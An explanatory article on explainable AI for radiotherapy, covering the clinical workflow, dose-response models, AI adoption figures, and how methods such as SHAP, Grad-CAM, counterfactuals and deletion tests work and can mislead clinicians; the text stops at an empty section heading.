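# Designing explainable AI for radiotherapy and other high-precision clinical work

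## Radiotherapy, the people who deliver it and the AI they check

Radiotherapy treats disease, mostly cancer, with planned doses of ionising radiation. In its most common form, a machine called a linear accelerator aims beams at a tumour from outside the body over several sessions, called fractions. Much of the work happens before the first session, when staff decide what the beams should hit and what they should spare. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a first version of much of this work by outlining organs, predicting doses, drafting treatment plans and flagging possible errors. Clinicians are still responsible for the result, so they have to check it. Explainable AI methods are meant to help them by providing, with an output, information intended to show why the system produced it.

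The radiation oncologist (in the UK, the clinical oncologist) is the doctor who prescribes the treatment and is responsible for it. The medical physicist is responsible for the accuracy of the equipment, the dose calculations and the dose checks. A planner, often called a dosimetrist, designs the beams. Radiation therapists (in the UK, therapeutic radiographers) scan and position the patient and run the machine. The division of work between these jobs varies by hospital. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres for King's College London. At those centres, radiographers, dosimetrists and clinical scientists all drew organ outlines, and the oncologist approved them.

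### From the scan to the prescription

To plan radiotherapy for a patient with a lung tumour that has reached nearby lymph nodes and cannot be removed surgically, radiation therapists first make a CT scan with the patient in the treatment position. The scan is a stack of up to a hundred cross-sections. On these, someone has to draw contours, which are the outlines of the tumour and of the organs at risk. For this patient, those organs include the healthy lung, the heart, the oesophagus and the spinal cord. Planners work out the dose from the contours, so a mistake in one affects every later step. Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contouring in transition* that an outline that misses part of the tumour can leave that part underdosed, and one that takes in too much sends dose into healthy tissue.

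Auto-contouring software drafts the organ outlines in minutes. The tumour is harder to outline, partly because collapsed lung beside it can look much the same on CT. Some products attempt it, but in the English centres oncologists still drew the tumour themselves. Because the software is trained on contours that people drew, Gianoli, De Bernardi and Parodi (2024), in *Under the hood*, expect its accuracy to stay within the range of disagreement between human operators.

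That describes typical cases. The review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) warns that gross errors still happen, including contours in the wrong part of the body. A radiographer told Baeza and colleagues that when patients lay face down, a position one doctor at that centre preferred, one tool swapped left and right and put the head of the femur outside the body. A reviewer is unlikely to miss errors like these, but also has to look for ones that are easier to miss, such as a spinal cord contour that drifts by a few millimetres over a few slices.

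The oncologist then prescribes the dose in gray (Gy), the unit for energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. For a tumour like this one, 60 Gy in 30 fractions over six weeks is a common prescription. The dose is a compromise between the probability of controlling the tumour and the probability of damaging healthy tissue.

### Why a few per cent of dose matter

Tumour control probability (TCP) is the chance that the treatment leaves no tumour cell capable of regrowth. The simplest textbook model is

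$$\mathrm{TCP} = e^{-N\,S(D)}$$

where $N$ is the number of such cells at the start and $S(D)$ is the fraction that survives a total dose $D$. The product is the expected number of survivors. If cells live or die independently, the exponential gives the chance that the actual number is zero.

A made-up example shows how steeply the probability of tumour control can rise with dose. Suppose the tumour holds a billion such cells and every 2 Gy kills half of those remaining. A dose of 60 Gy then halves the population 30 times, leaving 0.93 cells on average and a 39% probability of control. That probability falls to 7% with 5% less dose and rises to 72% with 5% more. Curves for real groups of patients are much flatter because tumours differ in sensitivity, but control still rises with dose.

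Normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) is the chance of a particular injury to a healthy organ. It also climbs with dose along an S-shaped curve, which the widely used Lyman model writes as

$$\mathrm{NTCP} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D - D_{50}}{m\,D_{50}}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the organ's dose expressed as a single equivalent figure, $D_{50}$ is the dose at which half of patients suffer the injury, $m$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the spinal cord, the risk of serious damage with 2 Gy fractions is usually estimated at about 0.2% after 50 Gy and about 6% after 60 Gy. The damage can cause paralysis, so planners commonly limit the cord's dose to 45 to 50 Gy.

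The patient's tumour needs a dose that the spinal cord cannot safely take, and the two may lie only a centimetre or two apart. The planner has to make the dose fall sharply between them, and in that region an error of a few millimetres in a contour or in the patient's position can change the dose by several gray. Tolerances are therefore tight. As rules of thumb, departments try to keep the delivered dose within about 5% of the prescription, the machine's output within about 2%, and the patient's position within a few millimetres.

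Both models describe populations. Gianoli and colleagues note that they cannot tell an oncologist what dose suits one particular patient, since sensitivity varies from person to person, and that researchers hope AI can. The example they give for lung cancer is a system that Lou and colleagues published in 2019. A neural network read the planning scan and produced a risk score, and a second model combined the score with the dose and the tumour type to find a dose that would keep the predicted chance of failure at 24 months below 5%. Lou and colleagues trained it on 849 patients, most of whom had received 50 Gy in five fractions, a schedule of few, large doses. On 95 other patients it predicted failure with an AUC of 0.77. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a patient whose treatment fails above one whose treatment succeeds; 0.5 is guessing.)

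Such a system is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. It is a long way from routine use. According to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, many outcome models still rely on retrospective data and have not been robustly tested at other hospitals, and very few have reached prospective trials. The system's output is also harder to check than a contour. An oncologist can compare an outline of the heart with the scan, whereas nothing on the scan shows whether 54 Gy would have been better than 50 Gy.

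### From the plan to the last fraction

To make the plan, the planner sets a target dose for the tumour and dose limits for the organs, and an optimiser searches for beam settings that come close to meeting them. These goals usually conflict, so the planner adjusts them and runs the search again, often several times. AI models can shorten this process by learning from a department's past plans to predict what dose is achievable for a given anatomy. They predict either a dose-volume histogram (a curve showing how much of an organ receives at least a given dose) or a full three-dimensional dose map, which further software turns into machine settings. Such models often learn a department's habits, which may not produce the best possible treatment. The planner and the approving oncologist therefore have to judge whether the trade-off suits this patient. For example, a plan can meet every numerical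 limit but spare the heart by giving more dose to the lungs, in a patient whose lungs are already failing.

The medical physicist then checks that the dose calculation is right and that the machine can deliver the plan, typically by recalculating the dose with independent software or measuring the beams. AI can flag plans or contours that look unlike earlier ones. The physicist has to decide whether a flag marks a real error and how much to rely on the absence of a flag.

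On each treatment day the radiation therapists position the patient, take a cone beam CT on the treatment machine, compare it with the planning scan and shift the couch until the two line up. They also look for changes that moving the couch can't fix, such as a collapsed part of the lung that has reopened. In spring 2026 ASTROnews, the magazine of the American Society for Radiation Oncology, described an algorithm from the start-up AcuityRT that scores these daily images by the probability of a clinically significant deviation, so that oncologists can look at the worrying ones first.

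During a treatment session, a detector behind the patient (a portal imager) can record the radiation that passes through, and physicists can compare it with what they expected. This is one of the few ways to catch an error in the dose the patient actually receives. Heising, Verhaegen and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward a human‐centric co‐design methodology for AI detection* that departments rarely make this comparison, because reading the images takes too long for staff to act on an error in time. A neural network can sort the deviations by type, and the team, based at the Maastro clinic in Maastricht, prototyped an interface for physicists to check its classifications.

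Lung tumours often shrink over six weeks, and patients lose weight. If the anatomy has changed enough, the team adapts the treatment by redrawing the contours and making a new plan, either between fractions or while the patient lies on the couch. Adapting while the patient is on the couch depends heavily on automatic contours and leaves the least time to check them.

### What departments use now

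UK cancer centres use AI for contouring far more than for anything else. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025*, which every UK cancer centre answered, 81% of centres used AI to contour tumours or organs, and 35% used it for quality assurance and plan checking, the next most common use. Adoption has grown quickly. A year earlier, 63% of centres used AI for any purpose, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. Among centres that use AI for contouring, 76% said it had reduced their workload. Only 22% of those using it for plan checking said so, and the rest saw no change.

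Figures from elsewhere are less certain. In German-speaking countries, 65.7% of the 163 respondents to Vorbach and colleagues' survey reported routine use in mid-2024. The share was 36% among respondents from non-university hospitals. Only 12% of those invited took part, and people who use such software may well be more likely to respond. Researchers who interviewed staff at 18 Dutch centres reported that eleven had implemented auto-contouring successfully, according to *Abstract Book PART II* from the 2026 congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO).

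No count of automatic planning use is as good as the British one for contouring. Heising and colleagues rank automatic planning behind auto-contouring among widely implemented tools. In Sohn's survey, *Adoption, Perceptions, and Barriers to Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Oncology*, 79% of respondents named auto-contouring as an application and 15% named treatment planning. The survey has not been peer reviewed, and its 34 respondents, nearly all physicists, came from a 2025 conference and a mailing list. The co-chairs of the American society's AI task force, however, write in ASTROnews that many clinics routinely use planning support built on models of past plans. The two accounts probably differ over what counts as AI, since some of that software uses fairly simple statistics and has been around for years.

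A clinical scientist told Baeza and colleagues that drawing the organs by hand took between half an hour and two hours per patient, and that the contouring software takes five or ten minutes. Staff at all five centres were positive about the software, and one oncologist said they could no longer do without it. These are users' impressions, mostly after a year or more with the tools, and the interviewers did not measure accuracy.

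A companion study, *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026), did examine contours and timing, using data on 626 patients from eight NHS departments. With AI, staff typically had organ contours on the day they started them, compared with a median of three days by hand. That advantage had disappeared by the end of contour review, which both groups reached a median of seven days after the scan. The wait from scan to first treatment was 17 days with AI and 15 without, with no significant difference after adjusting for other factors. The time saved was lost mainly because departments book review sessions in advance, so finished contours had to wait for a reviewer. No department switched to AI during the study, so the comparison is between different departments and periods, but a bottleneck at review is plausible.

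Oncologists reviewed all of the manual contours, but they were the first to review only 38% of the AI contours. Dosimetrists were the first to review 43%, and therapeutic radiographers 14%.

### Checking the output of a black box

Nearly all of these tools are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights and passes on the result. To train one for contouring, developers give it scans that experts have already contoured, measure how far its contours differ from theirs, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the difference. The finished network may have millions of weights, none of which corresponds to anything a clinician would recognise, such as "edge of the oesophagus". A model is called a black-box model when users cannot see how it gets from input to output by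 inspecting it.

Researchers disagree about how much opacity matters in radiotherapy. Heising and colleagues treat it as a barrier between clinicians and the system. Baeza and colleagues think it is largely irrelevant for contours, because a contour describes something visible and a professional can judge it by looking. Staff told them that they review a draft from the software exactly as they would a colleague's. Both views can be right for different outputs, since a reviewer may have nothing visible against which to check a predicted dose or an error alert. Even for contours, Baeza and colleagues' argument holds only if the boundary is visible on the scan and the reviewer actually looks.

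Checking AI contours is difficult because most of them have little wrong with them. In the study by Inverarity and colleagues, first reviewers judged that 15.9% of the AI contour sets they scored needed no edits, 64.4% needed minor edits, 16.2% moderate edits and 3.5% major edits. At that rate, someone who reviews twenty sets a week would see one needing major edits about twice in three weeks. The scores count only the errors that reviewers noticed, so a set with an error that nobody saw was recorded as acceptable.

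The people doing this are short of time. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK has 17% fewer consultant clinical oncologists than it needs, and staff in the English centres said they had largely used the hours saved on drawing to treat more patients and refine plans. One oncologist in the census asked for "active questioning of whether the AI has got it wrong". That is easier to do at a desk than at an adaptive treatment machine. A radiographer who treats pelvic cancers told Baeza and colleagues that if contouring takes even five minutes longer, the patient's bladder can fill enough to push the target out of place. Redrawing every organ by hand to check the software would take at least half an hour, so the radiographer has to choose which contours to look at closely and accept the rest.

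## What an explanation is and how explanations are produced

An explanation is meant to show why a system produced its output. A radiographer may want one from contouring software to help decide which contours to check closely. It may be a coloured overlay on the scan, a list of percentages, an earlier patient's plan or a paragraph of text. Each form suits a different question, and a clinician who uses one to answer the wrong question may be worse off than with no explanation.

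### Terms that authors define differently

Most writers on the subject use the words "explainable" and "interpretable", but they define them differently. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 371 studies, calls a model interpretable if a person can follow directly how it turns inputs into outputs. It defines explainability as a system's ability to generate reasons or visual evidence for its outputs, often through a separate method applied after training (a post hoc method). *Accelerating Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Radiotherapy through Explainability* (Heising, 2023) calls a model explainable if it is clear how it reached its prediction, and an output interpretable if it is clear why the model gave it, for instance because the user knows which inputs mattered most.

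These definitions nearly reverse the meanings of "explainable" and "interpretable". Fotopoulos and colleagues would call a neural network that comes with a chart of its most important inputs explainable but not interpretable, while Heising would call it interpretable but not explainable. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* and Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, broadly use the words as Fotopoulos and colleagues do. Hrinivich, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Interpretable and explainable machine learning models in oncology*, relay definitions close to Heising's. A hospital that reads "interpretable" in a product description therefore has to find out which meaning applies.

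Transparency is a broader term, which Fotopoulos and colleagues use for openness about a model's structure, data and assumptions. They distinguish three levels: a person can reproduce the model's reasoning in their head, understand each of its parts, or understand the procedure that trained it. A manufacturer can be open about the training scans even if nobody could follow the network's calculations.

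Clinical justification is different again, because it concerns the decision more than the model. It gives the reasons an action is right for the patient. Suppose planning software proposes a plan that keeps the spinal cord below 45 Gy. An accurate explanation might be that nearly all of the department's past plans did so. The justification is the evidence that higher doses can paralyse people. Some definitions don't separate the two. *Balancing accuracy and interpretability of machine learning approaches*, a 2019 paper on predicting radiotherapy outcomes, describes interpretability in medicine as a physician's ability to accept and interpret a decision in a scientifically sound way, without having to explain the algorithm's behaviour. A physician can do that with a black box if its output happens to agree with a guideline.

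### Five purposes in radiotherapy

Researchers and clinicians use explanations in radiotherapy for five purposes. One is knowledge discovery, in which they hope to learn something from a model that works. *New Insights into Automatic Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy* (2025) applied explanation methods to a planning agent, a program that had learned by trial and error, to find out how it makes decisions. If the agent has found a good way of trading one organ's dose against another's, human planners might copy it.

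In model verification, developers check that a model bases its predictions on sensible features. The same paper cites a network that Hosny and colleagues published in 2018, which predicted the risk of death from CT scans of patients with lung cancer. A saliency map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image mattered to the prediction, highlighted the tumour and the dense tissue around it. If it had highlighted the treatment couch, that would have suggested the model was relying on something irrelevant.

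Explanations can also be used to improve the model. *Explainable AI*, a 2023 article on radiology, describes using visual explanations to rank the images a model should learn from next, which improved its performance.

The other two purposes arise when a clinician is working on a particular patient's case. One is clinical verification, which means checking a single output. *Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review* (2026) concerns the medical physicist's check of a treatment plan. Earlier anomaly-detection software for this check gave encouraging results but was hard to interpret. A physicist who learns only that a plan is unusual still has to go through its settings to find out why.

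Clinical justification means giving reasons for acting on the output. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* proposes that explanations could help clinicians judge whether a predicted adverse event is plausible and which modifiable factors contributed to it. Identifying those factors is an ambitious goal, because a factor can raise the predicted risk without affecting the patient.

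An explanation method that serves one purpose may fail at another. For example, a developer looking at hundreds of saliency maps can tolerate a few odd ones, but a clinician has only one map for a given patient.

Fotopoulos and colleagues counted the kinds of explanation used in 371 cancer imaging studies published between 2017 and 2024. Of these studies, 82% relied on post hoc methods alone. Just over half of those used visual overlays, and 36% used scores for the importance of each input. Seven studies used text and six used examples. The figure for text is probably out of date, because language models had only begun to appear in this literature when the count ended.

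### Dividing a prediction into shares

A feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed to an output. The best-known method, SHAP, is based on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted Shapley values to machine learning under that name.

A made-up model with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts the probability of lung injury after radiotherapy, compared with a baseline patient who receives a low lung dose and does not smoke.

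| Lung dose | Smoker | Predicted lung toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 10% |
| High | No | 20% |
| Low | Yes | 14% |
| High | Yes | 30% |

A patient with both risk factors is at 30%, which leaves 20 percentage points above the baseline to divide. If the dose comes first, it adds 10 points (from 10% to 20%) and smoking then adds 10 more. If smoking comes first, it adds 4 points and the dose then adds 16. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders, so the dose gets (10 + 16)/2 = 13 points and smoking gets (10 + 4)/2 = 7. For any number of inputs the formula is

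$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out input $i$. The term $f(S)$ is the model's prediction when it has the patient's values for only the inputs in $S$, so the square brackets give the change in the prediction when input $i$ is added to that group. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half.

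Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division into additive shares with three properties. The baseline and the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets a share of zero, and an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present.

These demands are reasonable, but a clinician can still misread the result. In the example, the dose adds 10 points by itself and smoking adds 4. The other 6 appear only when the two occur together, and the method splits them equally between the two. A bar chart showing 13 and 7 hides this interaction. Someone who wants to know how far the prediction would drop if the planner lowered the lung dose to baseline would probably read off 13 points, but the table shows that the answer is 16.

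The shares also depend on the baseline. SHAP normally starts from the average prediction over a set of patients, whereas the example used a single reference patient. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the share as the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. A patient with an average lung dose therefore gets a share of zero for lung dose, however dangerous that dose is. Comparing the same patient with a different group changes the shares but not the prediction.

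The calculation needs a prediction for every combination of inputs. Two inputs give four combinations and twenty give more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of combinations. It also has to fill in the inputs that each combination leaves out, and it commonly uses values from other patients, as though the inputs were independent. Measures of dose are rarely independent. For example, a patient's mean lung dose and the fraction of the lung receiving at least 20 Gy rise and fall together, so taking the two values from different patients can produce a prediction for a patient who could not exist.

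### Showing where the network found its evidence

For scans, the usual explanation is a saliency map, and Grad-CAM is the most common family of methods for making one in cancer imaging. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly a pattern appears at each place. Later layers respond to more complex patterns, usually on coarser grids. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, after which many networks discard information about position.

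The method first asks how much the score for a class $c$, say "tumour", would change if each number in feature map $A^k$ rose slightly. It averages these gradients over the $Z$ positions in the map to get one weight for the whole map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

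$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the overlay is bright. Where the values are 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5, which the software sets to zero, so the overlay stays blank. Finally, the software stretches the grid to the size of the scan and colours it.

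In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14. If that grid were stretched over a CT slice 50 cm wide, each cell would be about 3.6 cm across. Smooth colouring makes the map look much finer. Finer grids and cropped images make each cell cover a smaller area, but a radiotherapy reviewer may be looking for an error of a few millimetres.

The map also omits regions that counted against the class by design, because negative values are set to zero. It shows where the evidence was but not what it was, so a bright patch on the edge of a tumour could reflect the tumour's texture, its shape or an implanted metal marker. Researchers have to test separately whether the patch matches what the network computed at all.

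### Asking what would have changed the output

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a case that would have changed the model's decision. The software searches for the nearest case with a different output, so someone has to decide what counts as near. If the lung toxicity model raised a warning above 25%, the patient at 30% would have two simple counterfactuals. The prediction would be 14% with a low lung dose and 20% without smoking. Either change would cancel the warning, but a planner can change only the dose.

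*Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* gives an example in which the model would no longer label a patient "high risk" if their LDL cholesterol dropped by about 30 mg/dL and their ST-segment depression dropped from 1.8 to 0.4. Doctors can treat cholesterol, but ST-segment depression is a feature of the heart's electrical trace that can indicate a poor blood supply, so they would have to treat its cause. The paper repeats a warning that counterfactuals should respect causal rules and be feasible.

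Counterfactuals for scans are harder to produce because they require a plausible altered image. *From black box to white coat* (2026), a doctoral thesis from Maastricht, did this by systematically varying the size of the tumour given to a detection model and recording when the output changed. This shows a physicist how sensitive the model is to tumour size, a clinically meaningful quantity. The thesis presents the approach as a promising alternative to heatmaps, but concludes that current explanation methods don't yet meet radiotherapy's safety requirements.

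### Comparing the patient with earlier ones

Clinicians often reason from patients they have treated before, and software can imitate this by retrieving similar cases. A network reduces each scan to a list of numbers. The software then compares the new patient's list with those of earlier patients and displays the patients whose lists are closest, perhaps with their plans or outcomes. An oncologist can see that five earlier patients with similar anatomy received a lower heart dose, and ask why this plan is different.

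Cases shown to explain an output may be similar by the network's measure but not by the oncologist's. If a separate search finds them afterwards, they are useful for comparison but may have played no part in the prediction. Some networks instead calculate their output from the similarity between parts of the image and stored examples, called prototypes. These examples are part of the calculation, although the measure of similarity may be just as obscure.

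### Using a model that people can follow

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a user can follow its calculation. Logistic regression is the standard example in medicine. In a simple version of the lung toxicity model, the baseline odds are 1 to 9, high lung dose multiplies them by 2.25, and smoking multiplies them by about 1.47. For a patient with both, the odds are about 0.37, a probability of 27%. A user can check this arithmetic with a calculator and can also see that the model assumes the two factors multiply the odds independently, which is why it gives 27% rather than the 30% in the earlier table.

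Only 21 of the studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed used models of this general kind. They included a rule-based model for the response of lung tumours to chemoradiation and a classifier for radiotherapy toxicity that used readable rules. Some others built recognisable steps into a neural network, so that it first reported the shape or margin of a lung nodule and then used these to predict whether the nodule was malignant. A radiologist can disagree with the reported shape or margin but cannot see how the network judged it.

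Sources disagree on whether transparency reduces accuracy. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* holds that it typically limits performance on complex images, while *Explainable AI* argues that the trade-off is not inevitable. The answer probably depends on the input. A simple model may lose little accuracy when it uses six clinical measurements, but no known short list of rules outlines an oesophagus on CT as well as a neural network does.

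### Describing the model as a whole

The methods above mostly explain a single output. Global information describes the model across many patients: who was in the training data, how often the model has been right, and for which patients. It helps a clinician decide whether the tool suits a particular patient. *Towards a safe and efficient clinical implementation of machine learning* (Barragán-Montero et al., 2022) discusses a model's dependence on its data separately from interpretability and explainability.

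Such information can be more useful than a detailed account of a single prediction. An oncologist who knows that Lou and colleagues trained their dose model mostly on five-fraction treatments has good reason to doubt its advice for a patient due to have 30 fractions, whatever a saliency map shows.

Overall accuracy also needs to be measured on patients like those the tool will be used for. Barbosa and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.931 on images from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data, but 0.815 on images from a third. Markings that identified the hospital and department may have helped it at the first two, because pneumonia was more common in some places than in others. The first figure alone would have misled the third hospital. Even with an accurate overall figure, a reviewer can't tell whether a particular contour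 is wrong, so uncertainty estimates for single cases are meant to help with that.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It produces a rationale for its answer in the same way. A rationale written after the answer can't have influenced it. If the model first writes out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought, it predicts the answer from text that includes those steps, so they can affect the answer.

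Barbosa and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 83.9% on questions in the style of medical licensing examinations when its prompt included worked examples, and 87.3% when it also wrote out intermediate steps. Developers have since built this step-by-step method into the models themselves. But even when the written steps improve the score, they may not accurately describe the model's computation, and Barbosa and colleagues warn that a rationale may contain bias, invented facts and faulty logic.

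Developers can also apply attribution to language models. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a version of SHAP that gives each input token a share of the output, and calls this more reliable than displaying the model's attention weights. These internal numbers control how tokens draw on one another, and they don't always match the words that influenced the answer.

A language model's explanation is even weaker evidence when it concerns another system's work. A hospital might ask a language model why separate software drew a contour as it did. Unless the model has information about how that software worked, it can only offer reasons why somebody might draw such a contour. These reasons may be clinically sound and help a reviewer, but they are guesses about why the software drew it.

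### What "why" means for a contour

A contouring network typically gives each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, a probability of belonging to the organ. The software draws the outline where that probability crosses a threshold, often one half. So the literal answer to "why is the line here?" is that the probability crosses the threshold here, which is true but unhelpful.

A reviewer probably wants to know why the contour is here rather than three millimetres further out. The tissue may visibly change at that point, which the reviewer can confirm on the scan. Or there may be no visible edge, as can happen between a tumour and collapsed lung, and the network has put the line where such lines usually fell in its training data. In that case, the oncologist should check another type of scan. The people who drew the training contours may also have followed a convention about what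 to include, and the reviewer then needs to know whether the department follows the same one.

Grad-CAM was designed for networks that give a whole image a single score, so a developer who wants to use it on a contour must first choose a score, such as the sum of the network's outputs over all voxels inside the outline. The resulting map is likely to highlight the organ, which the reviewer has already seen.

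Counterfactuals can give a more specific answer by showing how the output changes when an input is removed. *CausalX-Net* is a network that outlines brain tumours from several types of MRI. When researchers removed the scan taken with a contrast agent, the region labelled as enhancing tumour disappeared in 25 of 30 cases. The paper concludes that the voxels in that region depended on the contrast scan and likely represent living tumour, a possible target for extra dose.

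The first conclusion follows, at least for this artificial change to the input. It is also roughly as expected, since "enhancing" means that the tissue takes up contrast and looks bright on that scan. The second conclusion is about the patient, and deleting a scan cannot establish it. The paper offers some separate support for it, because its maps agreed with regions that pathology had confirmed in ten patients. The five cases in which the region did not disappear may be more interesting for checking the network, because it marked enhancement without the scan that shows it.

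Gianoli and colleagues link the quick arrival of commercial contouring software to how easily experts can verify and correct its results. An explanation can add the most where the scan doesn't show the boundary, because experts can't verify the contour there.

### Whether an attribution reveals a cause

Clinicians must wait to see whether a toxicity prediction was right, so they need an explanation more but are less able to check it. In the worked example, high lung dose received 13 points and smoking 7. These points are each factor's contribution to the model's prediction, and they don't establish that the dose will cause about two thirds of the patient's extra risk.

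The shares are causal only in the sense that changing an input changes the model's output. They do not directly show what would happen in the patient's lung. The model learned which characteristics went together with toxicity in past patients, which can happen for many reasons. Patients with large tumours tend to receive higher lung doses, and they may also start with poorer lungs. If the model has no measure of lung function, the share for dose will include some of the risk due to poor lungs. A new plan with a lower lung dose would then reduce the predicted risk more than the real risk.

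The error can go the other way. Oncologists may give gentler plans to frail patients, who suffer more toxicity anyway, and a model trained on their records could associate low doses with harm. Smoking raises the prediction in the made-up model, but several real studies of radiation pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lung, have found lower rates among smokers. A network trained on such patients could correctly assign smoking a negative share, but that would not justify advising a patient to smoke.

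A more accurate attribution method would not help here, because it would still describe a model that had learned associations. Counterfactuals have the same limit, even though "if the dose had been lower, the risk would have been 14%" sounds much more like a statement about treatment. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* suggests that explanations can show which modifiable factors contributed to a predicted adverse event. This holds for contributions to the prediction, but to learn whether changing a factor would protect the patient, researchers need a trial, or an analysis that measures the other differences between patients and states its assumptions about them.

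For lung dose, much of that evidence already exists outside the model, in decades of work on how injury rises with dose. Because of that work, an oncologist who sees a large share for lung dose can sensibly ask the planner to reduce the dose. There is no such knowledge about an unfamiliar input, such as a texture measurement from the planning scan, so a large share for it is a reason to investigate the measurement but not yet to change the treatment.

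## Whether an explanation truthfully describes the model

If an oncologist questions a plan because an explanation attributes much of a toxicity prediction to lung dose, they are assuming that the explanation describes the model correctly. It may not, because explanation methods make approximations, and a chart or coloured overlay looks just as convincing when those approximations fail.

### Fidelity, plausibility and stability

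Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) say in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a faithful saliency map identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Plausibility is how right an explanation looks to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. Stability, sometimes called consistency or robustness, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter.

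An explanation can have one of these properties and lack the others. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones. A map that highlights this information is implausible but faithful, and it reveals a fault in the classifier.

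A map can also look right and describe the model wrongly. In a made-up case, a hospital trains a network to detect lung tumours on CT. Most of the patients with tumours were scanned on the flat couch used for radiotherapy, and most of the others on a curved diagnostic couch, so the network learns to recognise the couch. The display software hides everything outside the patient's body and rescales the colours, which makes a faint response at the tumour appear bright red.

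| Change to the scan | Network's probability of a tumour |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Normal lung in place of the tumour | 88% |
| Curved couch in place of the flat one | 21% |

An oncologist who sees the red patch will probably conclude that the network found the tumour. The table shows that the tumour hardly affected the network's output, and that the network would probably miss the same tumour on a diagnostic scanner. Poolpol and colleagues warn that real maps can overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or how software prepared it, even if the network used other evidence.

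### Removing what the map highlights

The deletion test applies the logic of that table to a whole map. Software divides the scan into patches and ranks them by brightness on the map. It removes the brightest remaining patches, reruns the network and records its confidence, repeating until no patches are left. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the brightest patches first, so confidence should rise early.

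The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve. If the software removes patches in $K$ equal steps and $f(x_k)$ is the confidence after step $k$, the area is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(x_{k-1})+f(x_k)}{2}$$

Suppose a deletion test has four steps, and the network's confidence is 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with one map and 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 with another. The areas under the two curves are 0.33 and 0.61. The lower area is better for deletion, because it shows that the patches the first map ranked highest had more effect on the network's confidence.

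Poolpol and colleagues ran both tests on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches from 116 test scans in 5% steps and compared seven saliency methods with a random ranking. The results varied considerably with how they removed the patches. The table gives the deletion areas for the random ranking, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful.

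| How the patch disappears | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Painted white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Filled with the scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Cut out of the network's calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM did barely better than chance. The black was far outside the range of intensities in the scans, so the network's confidence probably fell because the image looked strange, regardless of which patches were missing. The test in the last row avoids this problem. The network was a transformer, which processes an image as patches that exchange information, so the researchers could exclude a patch from the processing without painting over it. Grad-CAM then did much better than chance, and HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM, the method it was meant to improve.

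In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues illustrate, every method that specifically explained the "malignant" score highlighted the lesion. Over the whole test set, the deletion areas for those methods ranged from 0.336 to 0.447, so a clinician could not have picked the more faithful methods by looking at the overlays. The network was right only 57% of the time. A map can describe a poor model faithfully, so this doesn't invalidate the test, but the ranking of methods may differ for a better network.

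### Scrambling the network's weights

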